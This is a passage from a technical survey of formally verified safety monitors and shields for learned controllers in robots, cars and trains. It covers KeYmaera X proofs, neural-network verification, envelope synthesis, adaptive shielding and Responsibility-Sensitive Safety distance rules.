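Here ε is the largest possible error in the distance. If the robot and the obstacle can each appear up to 10 centimetres away from their true positions, ε is 20 centimetres. With a similar margin of 2 metres, the cruise controller would have used a gap of 18 metres in its calculation and rejected the acceleration.

The preprint calls the assumptions "mild and reasonable", but the published version calls the one about detection errors strong, because in 2021 there was no method for verifying that an object detector stays within such a bound and no convincing evidence that position errors of limited size cover all the ways detectors fail.

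A detector can also miss an object. The detector in these experiments reports an object only if its score reaches 0.5. If a hazard scores 0.4, the monitor has no distance to check and allows actions that lead straight into it. Changing ε doesn't help, because there is no position to add a margin to.

Even small detection errors can cause problems if they change from one image to the next, because the safety theorem assumes that the detected positions themselves move as the model predicts. Suppose a robot at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre to stop, the obstacle is 1.15 metres away and ε is 0.1. If the detector reports 1.05 metres, the monitor subtracts ε and uses 0.95 metres, so even full braking fails the check. The program then has no permitted action, although braking would still be safe. The theorem excludes this situation by assuming that a safe action always exists. The proof for the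 two aircraft accounts for changing errors explicitly but requires a larger margin.

Hunt and colleagues use only the controller monitor. A model monitor with a tolerance for sensor error could flag an obstacle that jumps or vanishes between two images, but not one that the detector never found.

The zeros in the table therefore show that the method works when the detector works. The simulated images contained simple objects of constant size, and the detector had trained on pictures of the same objects. Real camera images can include rain, glare and objects missing from the training pictures.

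Researchers had recognised the problem before these experiments. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer described the formal specification of correct perception as an open question. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposed a research programme with separate safety specifications for vision systems in each application area.

Later work has approached perception errors in other ways. Nuzzo (2024), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, presents robustness contracts for verifying systems with learned controllers against such errors. A contract specifies what one component may assume about the others and what it guarantees, so engineers can verify the components separately. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists research on predicting failures in vision-based robot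 control with statistical guarantees. A statistical guarantee limits how often a prediction may be wrong, whereas the theorem by Hunt and colleagues requires the error bound to hold in every image.

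## A car steered by a neural network: the same formula checked while driving or proved beforehand

Hunt and colleagues kept their check running after training because the learner could still propose unsafe actions. An engineer could remove the check if a proof showed that the finished network never proposes an unsafe action. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a monitor formula both as a runtime check and as a property to prove in advance, for neural networks that drive a simulated car along a highway. The task comes from the 2025 ABZ conference's case study challenge, which provided a written specification and a simulator called highway-env.

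### One formula, two uses

Prebet and colleagues explain the idea with a car that moves along a line and must stay at a positive position p. Its controller sets the velocity directly, at least every T seconds:

```
ctrl:   v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0); t := 0
plant:  {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}
```

The loop invariant is p > 0, and ModelPlex derives this controller monitor:

`p⁺ = p ∧ p + T·v⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0`

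The controller has to leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity that keeps the car at a positive position for the whole cycle, and reset the clock. If the position p is 2 and the cycle time T is 0.5, a velocity of −3 passes because the car ends the cycle at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but −5 fails because it ends at 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

At runtime, the computer evaluates this formula on every velocity the network outputs. The check requires only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The computer also needs a fallback, such as v = 0, for when a velocity fails the check.

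Before deployment, the same formula can serve as a specification for the network:

`p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0`

Here v⁺ is the network's output for the input p, and the formula must hold for every p. The formula omits the conditions on the position and the clock because the network doesn't set either.

With T = 0.5, a network that always outputs −3 passes the runtime check at p = 2 but violates the specification, because it fails the check whenever p is 1.5 or less. A network that outputs −p meets the specification, because p − 0.5p is positive for every positive p. A runtime check would never reject this network's output at positive positions, so the car needs no fallback there.

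### What a proof about the network has to cover

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) showed in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that meeting such a specification is enough for safety. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a proved dL model with a loop invariant J and a controller monitor. A program then searches for an input that satisfies J but makes the network's output violate the monitor. If no such input exists, the network can replace the control envelope and the modelled system stays safe for any number of rounds.

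The search can ignore states outside J because the modelled system never reaches them. An engineer can also limit it to the range of values on which the network was trained. The search doesn't need to include the physics, which the dL proof already covers. Other tools compute the motion and the network's reactions together, step by step. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), these tools' approximation errors compound, so they can only give guarantees for a limited time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) also aims at guarantees without a time limit, for a car controlled by a neural network that must stay on the road, but uses general-purpose theorem provers.

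VerSAILLE's search tool, NCubeV, handles networks made of ReLUs. A ReLU outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise, so a network of them is piecewise linear. Existing verifiers exploit this, but they accept only linear conditions, and the formulas for braking distance contain squares. NCubeV therefore encloses each curved condition between straight lines, uses an existing verifier to search the pieces, and then checks every suspected counterexample exactly.

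Teuber and colleagues used NCubeV to check a cruise control network with four layers of 64 ReLUs. At first, about 3 percent of the inputs led to unsafe actions. After further training on such inputs, NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove the network safe for gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction, except in a small region with gaps below 0.08. An emergency braking controller is meant to handle that region. The best of four competing tools took 711 seconds to show that the network stays safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009 percent of the same states. The cars in this example can brake at 100, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds, so the network is a test case rather than a usable cruise control.

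### Two cars in one lane

In the highway model, the network's car follows another car in a single lane. The car in front may change its acceleration at any moment, up to its hardest braking B. The network's car acts at least every T seconds and can rely only on a weaker braking power b, because its brakes may not always deliver full force. (Prebet and colleagues also proved a version in which the network's car is in front, but they did not use it for the networks.)

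Let x and v be the position and speed of the network's car, y and w those of the car in front, and L the length of a car. The main part of the loop invariant is

`x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B)`

If both cars brake until they stop, the network's car stops behind the other one. The network outputs three numbers, one each for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and other software carries out the action with the highest number. The monitor always accepts braking. For the other two actions, it adds the effect of one more cycle to the left side of the inequality:

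- holding speed: T·v
- accelerating at A: (A/b + 1)·(A·T²/2 + T·v)

The term for accelerating also appears in the ground robot's stopping distance. Prebet and colleagues set T to 1 second, L to 5 metres, A and B to 5 metres per second squared, and b to 3 or 5. If b is 3 and both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the invariant requires their positions to be more than 65 metres apart. Holding speed requires more than 95 metres, and accelerating requires more than about 152 metres. At 100 metres, the network may brake or hold its speed, but not accelerate.

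The formula that ModelPlex derived also contained accelerations and clock values, which the network neither receives nor sets. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that they could drop these variables if the surrounding software resets the clock and carries out the chosen action correctly.

This assumption was false in the configuration supplied with the simulator. The "brake" action there lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then steers towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking lowers the target to 15, so the car still speeds up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained new networks that set the acceleration directly.

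### Two networks that failed verification

They first trained a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs. After it failed, they trained a smaller one with two layers of 16, reducing the size because larger networks take longer to verify. They also changed the training so that the smaller network started 80 percent of the runs from a state that satisfied the invariant, and another car had a 15 percent probability of beginning an emergency stop in each cycle.

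NCubeV proved neither network safe. It returned lists of regions, each containing inputs for which the network chooses an unsafe action. Prebet and colleagues then ran the simulator from a representative input in each region:

| | 512 ReLUs | 32 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the specification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with unsafe actions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
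| Crashes from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Because the monitor always accepts braking, every counterexample is a state in which the network held its speed or accelerated with too little room. Braking would have prevented all 538 of the larger network's crashes in ordinary traffic.

Many counterexamples did not end in a crash. The specification requires enough distance in case the car in front brakes as hard as it can, which rarely happens in the simulator's ordinary traffic. The simulator controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study congestion. Prebet and colleagues think this is one reason the larger network did not learn to brake in time. The simulator also always gave the network full braking power and seems to have started its runs from a narrow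 range of states.

In ordinary testing behind a hard-braking car, the smaller network had no crashes in 1,000 runs, while the larger one crashed in 996 of 1,000. Yet verification found thousands of states from which the smaller network crashes. The table doesn't show which network is safer, because the specifications differ and the number of regions doesn't measure their size.

### What each use costs

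Prebet and colleagues also ran the larger network with two kinds of runtime protection. A monitor in the style of VeriPhy replaced every rejected action with braking. A shield in the style of Fulton and Platzer's restricted learner chose the network's highest-rated action among those that passed. Both were Python programs without VeriPhy's guarantees for machine code. The slides by Prebet and colleagues give these averages over 1,000 runs, all of which started within the invariant:

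| Car in front | Measure | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary traffic | reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| ordinary traffic | crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| braking hard | reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| braking hard | crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

When the car in front braked hard, the monitor and the shield both prevented every crash and tripled the reward. In the ordinary traffic runs, the network did not crash even without protection. The monitor's interventions reduced the reward in those runs by about 5 percent, while the shield did not reduce it. The shield can let the car hold its speed when accelerating would be unsafe, and it did so in 6.3 percent of the steps, whereas the monitored car never held its speed.

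The study reports no evaluation time for the formula, but the time is probably negligible because the formula is similar to the ground robot's distance check, which takes only nanoseconds. The evaluation time also doesn't depend on the size of the network.

Verification takes minutes or hours, and an engineer has to repeat it whenever the network changes, although the dL proof stays the same. In the worst case, each additional ReLU doubles the time. Additional inputs can increase it even more steeply, which may partly explain why the 32-ReLU network still took almost two hours. But a successful proof removes the need for interventions and lets engineers use a network where no obvious fallback exists.

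By 2024, the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 ReLUs. These networks advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. The team proved two of the eight safe against intruders in level flight, taking about 20 minutes for each. NCubeV also searched the larger 512-ReLU car network, but it found counterexamples rather than a proof. Networks that interpret camera images are far larger.

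### Rounding and inexact brakes

VerSAILLE's proofs assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers and that the car carries out its commands exactly. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the method to bounded errors in sensing, calculation and actuation. The network then has to satisfy the monitor for every error within the bound.

The original cruise control envelope could not meet this requirement. It allowed states in which only braking at exactly the maximum rate was safe, so even a tiny error could cause a collision. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope and proved the network safe with acceleration errors of up to 1.0. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. They then generated code for the network that keeps rounding errors within the same bound.

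### Failures that only a running check can catch

A proof in advance can cover only the errors someone included in it. Suppose a proved network drives at 30 metres per second, 70 metres behind a car at the same speed, and b is 3. The car in front brakes, and so does the network's car, as its specification requires. But the road is wet, and the network's car slows at only 2 metres per second squared. It would have needed a gap of more than 140 metres to be safe.

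After one second the car's speed is 28 metres per second, but the model allows at most 27, so the model monitor fails even though the braking command passed the controller monitor. The warning may come too late, since the car is already braking as hard as it can. If the same discrepancy appears while the road ahead is clear, the car can slow down and keep a larger distance. A proved network therefore needs no controller monitor in the region the proof covers, but it still needs a model monitor to check the physics.

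The highway simulations contained an example of this problem. In 181 of the smaller network's crashes in ordinary traffic, and in 40 of its crashes behind a hard-braking car, the car would have crashed even if it had braked from the start. The dL proof rules this out. The cause was the simulator, which computes motion with Euler's method. A car that brakes from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, but in the simulator it needs 91.5, because the simulator takes ten steps per second and uses the speed from the start of each step. With smaller steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, while almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

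A strict model monitor would have flagged such deviations, but it would also have failed in most states, switching off the shield there as in Fulton and Platzer's method. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They had to widen the invariant's speed limits because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. This weaker check detects when the car has come too close, but it doesn't detect weakened brakes while the distance is still sufficient.

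A runtime check can also catch faults between the network and the brakes. A check on the acceleration that the software finally orders would reject the simulator's misleading "brake" command whenever speeding up is unsafe. A proof about the network's three output numbers would still be correct, even though the car would not do what those numbers specify.

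## Trains and other vehicles with unknown dynamics: computing and updating the envelope

A check derived from a proof can allow only what the model's control envelope allows, and people wrote the envelopes in the previous cases by hand. The cruise control learner could never hold a steady closing speed because nobody had written a branch that allowed it. An envelope also depends on numbers that describe the vehicle. Prebet and colleagues' highway model accounted for the possibility that the brakes might be weak, so the network's car had to keep a large distance even when its brakes worked perfectly.

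Researchers have worked on both limits, with trains as a main example. One method computes the envelope from an unfinished model, and another updates it while the train is running.

### A model with gaps

Engineers can usually list a machine's possible actions and describe its physics. Finding the exact conditions under which each action is safe is much harder, so Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, leave that part to a program. For a train at position p that must stop before a point e, the engineer writes:

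```
start:  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ □₁
ctrl:   (?□₂; a := A)  ∪  (?□₃; a := −B)
plant:  t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
safe:   e − p > 0
```

CESAR fills the three gaps. The formula in □₁ becomes part of the loop invariant, and □₂ and □₃ become the guards for accelerating and braking. At least one guard must be true in every state that satisfies the invariant, so that the train always has a safe action.

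Safety alone is easy to achieve. If □₁ is `false`, the theorem is true because the train can never start. CESAR therefore looks for the most permissive solution, which Kabra and colleagues define by a game between the controller and its environment. In each cycle the controller chooses an action, and the environment decides how long the cycle lasts and whether another one follows. The best invariant is the set of states from which the controller can win however the environment plays:

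`I = [((a := A ∩ a := −B); plant)*](e − p > 0)`

The sign `∩` marks the controller's choice of action, while the environment makes all other choices. The best guard for an action is [action; plant]I, which is true if the train is certain to be in a winning state after one cycle of that action. Kabra and colleagues prove that no other solution is more permissive.

An onboard computer can't evaluate this definition, because it would have to solve a game of unlimited length. CESAR first restricts the controller to picking one action and keeping it forever. A train that brakes in every cycle moves exactly like one that brakes without interruption, so the loop disappears. Solving the equations of motion and eliminating the quantifiers then gives □₁:

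`e − p > v²/(2B)`

The guard for accelerating requires this condition to hold after a full cycle of acceleration:

`e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)`

The guard for braking is `true`. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 2 s. It needs 200 metres to stop and may accelerate only if e is more than 261.5 metres away. If it accelerated at 250 metres from e, it would be 209 metres away after 2 seconds but would need 220.5 metres to stop.

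### When one action is not enough

Some systems have to change actions to stay safe. For example, a robot moves left along a corridor at constant speed V towards a junction. It can turn down into a second corridor of the same width, 2R, but if it misses the turn, it reaches a dead end. If the robot must stick to one action forever, it is safe only in the second corridor, where it can keep going down.

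CESAR then allows one change of action. The controller picks an action and the time after which it plans to switch, but the next control cycle may come up to T later. The first corridor therefore becomes safe only if VT < 2R. If the corridors are 2 metres wide and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, a cycle time of 1 second is short enough to make the turn, but 3 seconds is not.

With each additional change, the invariant stays the same or grows. If one change doesn't enlarge it, further changes won't either. The result may still fall short of the best solution, because some systems need an unlimited number of changes. Kabra and colleagues give the example of a car that has to keep a constant speed on a circular track.

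The proof that an invariant is the best possible shows that the environment can win from every state outside it. For the train, the proof compares two copies of the model, one that only brakes and one that may choose either action. If the braking copy is always at least as safe, then no controller can keep the train safe from a state where braking fails.

They tested CESAR on eight systems:

| System | Synthesis (s) | Check in KeYmaera X (s) | Best possible | Needs changes of action |
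|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 14 | 9 | yes | no |
| Sled | 20 | 8 | yes | no |
| Intersection | 49 | 44 | yes | no |
| Parachute | 46 | 8 | not shown | no |
| Curvebot | 26 | 9 | not shown | no |
| Coolant | 49 | 20 | yes | yes |
| Corridor | 20 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Power station | 26 | 17 | yes | yes |

KeYmaera X proved all eight envelopes safe. The two without an optimality result have differential equations that CESAR can't solve, so CESAR used invariants that may be stricter than necessary. The synthesis was automatic, but Kabra and colleagues did the optimality tests by hand.

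Quantifier elimination remains the main obstacle for larger models. Simplifying formulas at intermediate stages reduced the time for one benchmark from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds. CESAR also chooses only among actions the engineer lists.

The guards are plain arithmetic and could serve as controller monitors with little change. Kabra and colleagues say the envelopes are meant partly for monitoring, but their experiments cover only synthesis and proof.

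### One proof for many trains

The train formula requires a value for the braking power B. If the brakes may deliver anything between half and all of their nominal power, a fixed envelope must assume half. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent give a single safety proof that covers every possible value and let the train narrow the range as it runs.

In their first adaptive model, the controller orders an acceleration u between −B and A, and the train responds with

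`v′ = θu + φ`

Neither θ nor φ is known. The controller knows only a lower bound l on θ and an upper bound h on φ, so it can count on a braking rate of b = l·B − h. (It also uses an upper bound on θ to predict how much speed the train may gain.) The invariant is

`b > 0 ∧ p + v²/(2b) ≤ e`

KeYmaera X proves the theorem with all these quantities as symbols. The invariant has to meet the same requirements as before, and it must also ensure that a tighter bound never turns a permitted state into a forbidden one. Otherwise a train could end up outside the envelope just because new information tightened a bound.

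Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared and the train starts with l = 0.6 and h = 0.1. Its guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 metres per second squared, so at 20 metres per second it needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements later improve the bounds to l = 0.85 and h = 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.8 and the distance falls to 250 metres. The computer only has to put the new bounds into the formula.

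The program estimates θ by comparing accelerations measured under different commands. If increasing the command by 0.5 raises the measured acceleration by 0.45, θ is 0.9, apart from measurement noise. This method covers a continuous range of values, whereas Fulton and Platzer's multi-model learner could only eliminate candidates from a finite list.

The unknown can also be a function. In a second model, the slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration f(p) that depends on the train's position p. The engineer supplies an upper limit F on f and a number k that limits how much f can change per metre, so a measurement at one place also limits f nearby. As the train moves, its bound on f loosens at a rate of kv, where v is the train's speed, until new measurements tighten it.

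### What noisy measurements are worth

Mitsch and Platzer assumed a hard limit on sensor error for the two aircraft, so their guarantee was certain as long as that assumption held. Feng and colleagues also allow Gaussian noise, which has no hard limit, so a measurement with such noise can give only a bound that holds with a stated probability.

Let ωᵢ be the value of f measured at position pᵢ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the program gives n measurements equal weight, the bound is

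`f(p) ≤ average of (ωᵢ + k·|p − pᵢ|) + σ·z/√n`

The number z depends on the risk the program accepts, and is about 6 for a risk of one in a billion. More measurements reduce the effect of noise, but older ones come from places further back along the track. Suppose σ is 0.05 metres per second squared, k is 0.001 per second squared, and the train measures f once a second at 20 metres per second. The bound then exceeds the average measurement by these amounts, in metres per second squared:

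| Measurements | Margin for noise | Margin for distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Using 25 measurements is no better here than using one. The best number depends on the track and the sensor, so Feng and colleagues let a learned policy choose the weights and the risk. A poor choice loosens the bounds but does not invalidate the guarantee.

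The policy must choose which measurements to use before it sees their values. Otherwise it could measure the same slope many times, keep only the most favourable result and get a bound that is too low. The program also never reuses a measurement in a later cycle, because the earlier result may have influenced where the train went next.

Every probabilistic update uses up part of a safety budget, the total risk the engineer accepts. If the budget is ε, the main theorem guarantees that a run of any length stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the budget is used up, the program stops making such updates but keeps using the bounds it has already found. The theorem assumes that the initial bounds are correct and that the real physics and noise fit the model.

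### Trains, a river and an intruder

Feng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. One train repeatedly crossed the same hill, and another had to adapt to a new track in each run. A robot had to find a bridge across a river at night, using a lamp. In the fourth task, an aircraft had to work out whether an intruder was following the ACAS X collision avoidance rules.

They compared a learner without a shield, one with a fixed shield and one with an adaptive shield. All three learners had access to the estimates, but only the adaptive shield used them to widen the envelope. The table gives averages over three training runs. The varied tracks appear twice, once with a high ratio of slope variation k to noise σ and once with a low ratio.

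| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Varied tracks, high ratio | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Varied tracks, low ratio | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| River | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

Neither shielded learner crashed during training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost under the fixed shield. It also made the river task possible, which it had not been under the fixed shield because the robot could never use what it had learned about the bridge's position.

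The simulations satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so the absence of crashes was expected. A railway would have to justify its values for k, F and σ by other means. The first train model also treats θ as constant, and the program replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so if the brakes wore out after the train had measured them, the envelope would remain too permissive. The shield has a controller monitor and a fallback but no model monitor, so it would not report the change.

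Feng and colleagues derived working monitors using a compiler that turns each specification into a shield and a list of proof obligations. The Python implementation added less than 15 percent to training time. Of the 32 obligations for the four tasks, 27 needed little or no human help. An experienced KeYmaera X user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### Proof search with a language model

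Proofs for harder models can take an expert days to write. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write them. GPT-5 analyses the problem and proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. A wrong proposal wastes time and money, but it cannot produce a false theorem unless the prover has an error.

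The method proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically. Without the summaries it proved only two. One problem, about a reactor's cooling system, had taken a human expert three days. In the first set of four parallel attempts, GPT-5 found a proof of it in 47 minutes for about $7.

Another problem was a train with rolling resistance and air brakes whose force builds up gradually. It took 44 minutes and cost about 7 dollars. In a second experiment, GPT-5 also had to find the control conditions, and it succeeded on four of the five problems, including the train. However, the instructions for the train asked for a solution that ignored the air brakes and the resistance, so the experiment shows that the method can handle a complicated model, but not that it can find the most permissive envelope for one.

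Kabra and colleagues mention runtime monitors as a use for the computed conditions, but they report only proofs and synthesis.

### Checking envelopes from numerical tools

Numerical tools can compute envelopes for systems with many variables, but they round their results, and nobody has verified their code. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, let such a tool find the envelope and use dL to check the result. If E is the envelope and S the safety condition, two facts about a single cycle of length T are enough:

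```
E(x, u) ∧ t = 0 → [plant]S(x)
E(x, u) ∧ t = 0 → [plant](t = T → ∃u E(x, u))
```

The system must stay safe throughout the cycle, and another command must be permitted at the end. The tool represents the envelope as a zonotope, which is a symmetric polygon in two dimensions and a similar shape in higher ones. The prover bounds the motion with a polynomial and an error interval, encloses the result in a second zonotope, and then has to show that the second zonotope lies inside the first.

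Quantifier elimination would be too slow for this last step, so a numerical solver proposes a matrix that demonstrates the containment, and KeYmaera X only checks a few equations and inequalities. The proof rule allows for the solver's rounding errors.

Hellwig and colleagues tried the method on a point mass pushed by a force and on a jet engine. They proved the motion bounds but checked the containment by looking at a plot, although their rule would permit a formal proof. The bounds for the point mass are also too tight to cover the disturbance in the model, which can reach 0.1, because they allow an error of only about a millionth of a metre per second. The examples therefore illustrate the method but are not complete safety proofs.

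They did not derive monitors. A monitor would have to test whether a state and a command lie in the zonotope. The definition of a zonotope contains an existential quantifier, so an engineer would have to eliminate the quantifier beforehand or have the computer solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle.

Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations*, strengthen the basis for such checks. They show that, for linear differential equations over a limited time, dL can prove the accuracy of any sufficiently good linear approximation using only linear arithmetic. Efficient solvers for linear arithmetic can produce proofs that another program checks, so users would not need to trust the solver. The result covers only the motion, so it doesn't by itself provide a controller monitor.

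### Keeping a proof when the model changes

Engineers change their designs, and each change would normally require a new safety proof. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, carry the old proof over by proving a relation between the two models. The formula α ≤ β means that β can reach every state that α can reach from the same starting state. The proof then transfers by the rule

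`α ≤ β → ([β]S → [α]S)`

Suppose a train model that has been proved safe allows any acceleration that passes a test, and an engineer replaces this choice with coasting under the same test. The new model is a special case of the old one, so it is also safe. KeYmaera X only needs a proof about the changed line, and many such proofs can be automatic.

A change that looks harmless can block a program. If an engineer adds `?x = 0; x := 1` with a new variable x, the program may run normally once. Inside a loop, the test fails in the second round because x is now 1, and this blocks all further motion. A safety theorem would still be true of the blocked model, but it would no longer cover a train that keeps moving. Prebet and Platzer therefore have separate rules for changes that introduce variables.

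This rule is not enough when a change adds new behaviour. A train with weaker brakes can reach states that the original model β excludes, so α ≤ β is false for the changed model α, and the old safety proof does not transfer. Even when the proof does transfer, the engineer still has to use ModelPlex to derive a monitor that matches the changed model.

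## Self-driving software: derived checks as test judges and as guards

Engineers rarely write driving software with a proof in mind. Two studies start from existing driving rules or software, then build a dL model and use its conditions to judge simulated drives. A failed check does not change what the car does in either study. The same conditions can also serve as guards that stop a bad command before the car carries it out, and a passed check then means something different.

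### A rule for keeping distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that test drives cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe enough. Showing that a car meets their target of one fatal accident in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and every change to the planning software would require the same distance again. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, so RSS requires only that a self-driving car never cause an accident, as long as other road users behave within stated limits.

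The first rule is not to hit the car in front. Let v be the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to A during its response time ρ and must then brake at b or harder, while the front car may brake at up to B. The smallest safe distance is

`D = v·ρ + A·ρ²/2 + (v + A·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)`

or 0 if this is negative. Apart from the length of a car, it is the distance that the highway model for neural networks required before accelerating.

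Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation of a software library for RSS, suggests a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car (b) and 8 m/s² for the front car (B). Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car covers 21.75 metres while it responds, reaches 23.5 m/s and needs another 69 metres to stop. The front car stops within 25 metres, so the required gap D is 65.8 metres. A German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 36 metres.

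The result depends heavily on B. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared. If the front car braked that hard, it would stop within 17 metres, and a rear car that started 65.8 metres behind could hit it at about 8 metres per second. A larger B would prevent this but require longer gaps. With no limit on B, each car would have to treat the one in front as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

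### The rule as a dL model

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, turned the rule into a hybrid program. The rear car is at x with acceleration a, and the front car is at y with acceleration c:

```
free:     a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A);  c := *; ?(−B ≤ c ≤ A)
respond:  ((a := *; ?(a ≤ −b)) ∪ (?(v = 0); a := 0));
          ((c := *; ?(c ≥ −B)) ∪ (?(w = 0); c := 0))
ctrl:     (?(y − x ≥ D); free)  ∪  (?(y − x ≤ D); respond)
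plant:    t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, y′ = w, w′ = c, t′ = 1
                   & t ≤ ρ ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ w ≥ 0}
```

The response time has become the longest control cycle. The safety theorem says that x ≤ y after any number of cycles, and its loop invariant is

`x ≤ y  ∧  x + v²/(2b) ≤ y + w²/(2B)`

As in the highway model, the second part compares the cars' stopping points. If the rear car brakes at b or harder, its stopping point does not move forward. The front car's stopping point moves back only if that car brakes harder than B.

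The free-driving branch was harder to prove. Quantifier elimination could settle it in principle but would take too long. Strauss and Mitsch therefore proved that a gap large enough for the full response time is also large enough for any shorter time, then compared the terms of D with those of the motion one by one.

They also proved that D is as small as it can be. If the cars start any closer, say 65.7 metres apart in the example, some run of the model ends in a collision. This claim is a diamond formula because it only requires that one such run exists.

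Two further theorems cover cars that drive towards each other in the same lane, where both have to brake. Strauss and Mitsch use the same braking rate for both cars, which gives a safe distance of 182 metres with Intel's values when each car travels at 20 metres per second. RSS itself lets the car on the correct side brake more gently, which raises the distance to 205 metres. Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement to future work, so no theorem covers a car that cuts in.

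Two errors in the published formulas matter to anyone copying the formulas into a monitor. The printed D has A/2 instead of A·ρ²/2. This makes no difference at a response time of 1 second but shortens the distance by 5 metres at 2 seconds. The safety theorem would be false with that formula, so the error is presumably only in print. The printed response is missing a minus sign, so it requires the front car to accelerate at B or more. The theorem would be true with that condition, but it would not cover a front car that brakes while the gap is too short. The accompanying proof text describes the condition correctly.

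### From many controllers to one

The model allows many controllers, but a simulation has to run a specific one. Strauss and Mitsch relate that controller to the model by refinement, the relation α ≤ β also used to transfer proofs to changed train models.

Their concrete controller for free driving is `a := A; c := −B`. Assigning a particular value refines `a := *`, which allows any value. These values also pass the model's tests, because A and −B both lie between −B and A. The controller therefore refines the free-driving branch and inherits its safety. It runs the rear car at full throttle while the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, so it is a worst case for testing rather than a sensible way to drive. The printed proof does not cover the response branch.

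A program that runs also needs a fixed braking rate, cycle length and number of cycles, and a rule for gaps of exactly D. Once these are chosen and the motion is written as assignments, such as `x := x + v·t + a·t²/2`, only assignments, if-else branches and while loops remain, which Strauss and Mitsch translate into Python. They prove on paper that the Python program reaches only states that the hybrid program can reach, assuming that Python calculates with exact real numbers. Under that assumption, a collision in the Python simulation can also happen in the model, which helps to debug models that have no proof yet.

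Refinement can also turn a condition that is easy to prove into one that a computer can evaluate. For the aircraft system ACAS X, researchers had written two formulas for the region where an advisory is safe. One uses quantifiers and made the safety proof simpler, while the other has none and suits an onboard computer. The two are equivalent only under the model's starting assumptions, so the older proof rules could not replace one with the other inside the loop. Carrying the proof over by hand took more than 200 proof commands. Prebet and Platzer needed 16, because their method keeps track of the assumptions that hold where the formula is replaced.

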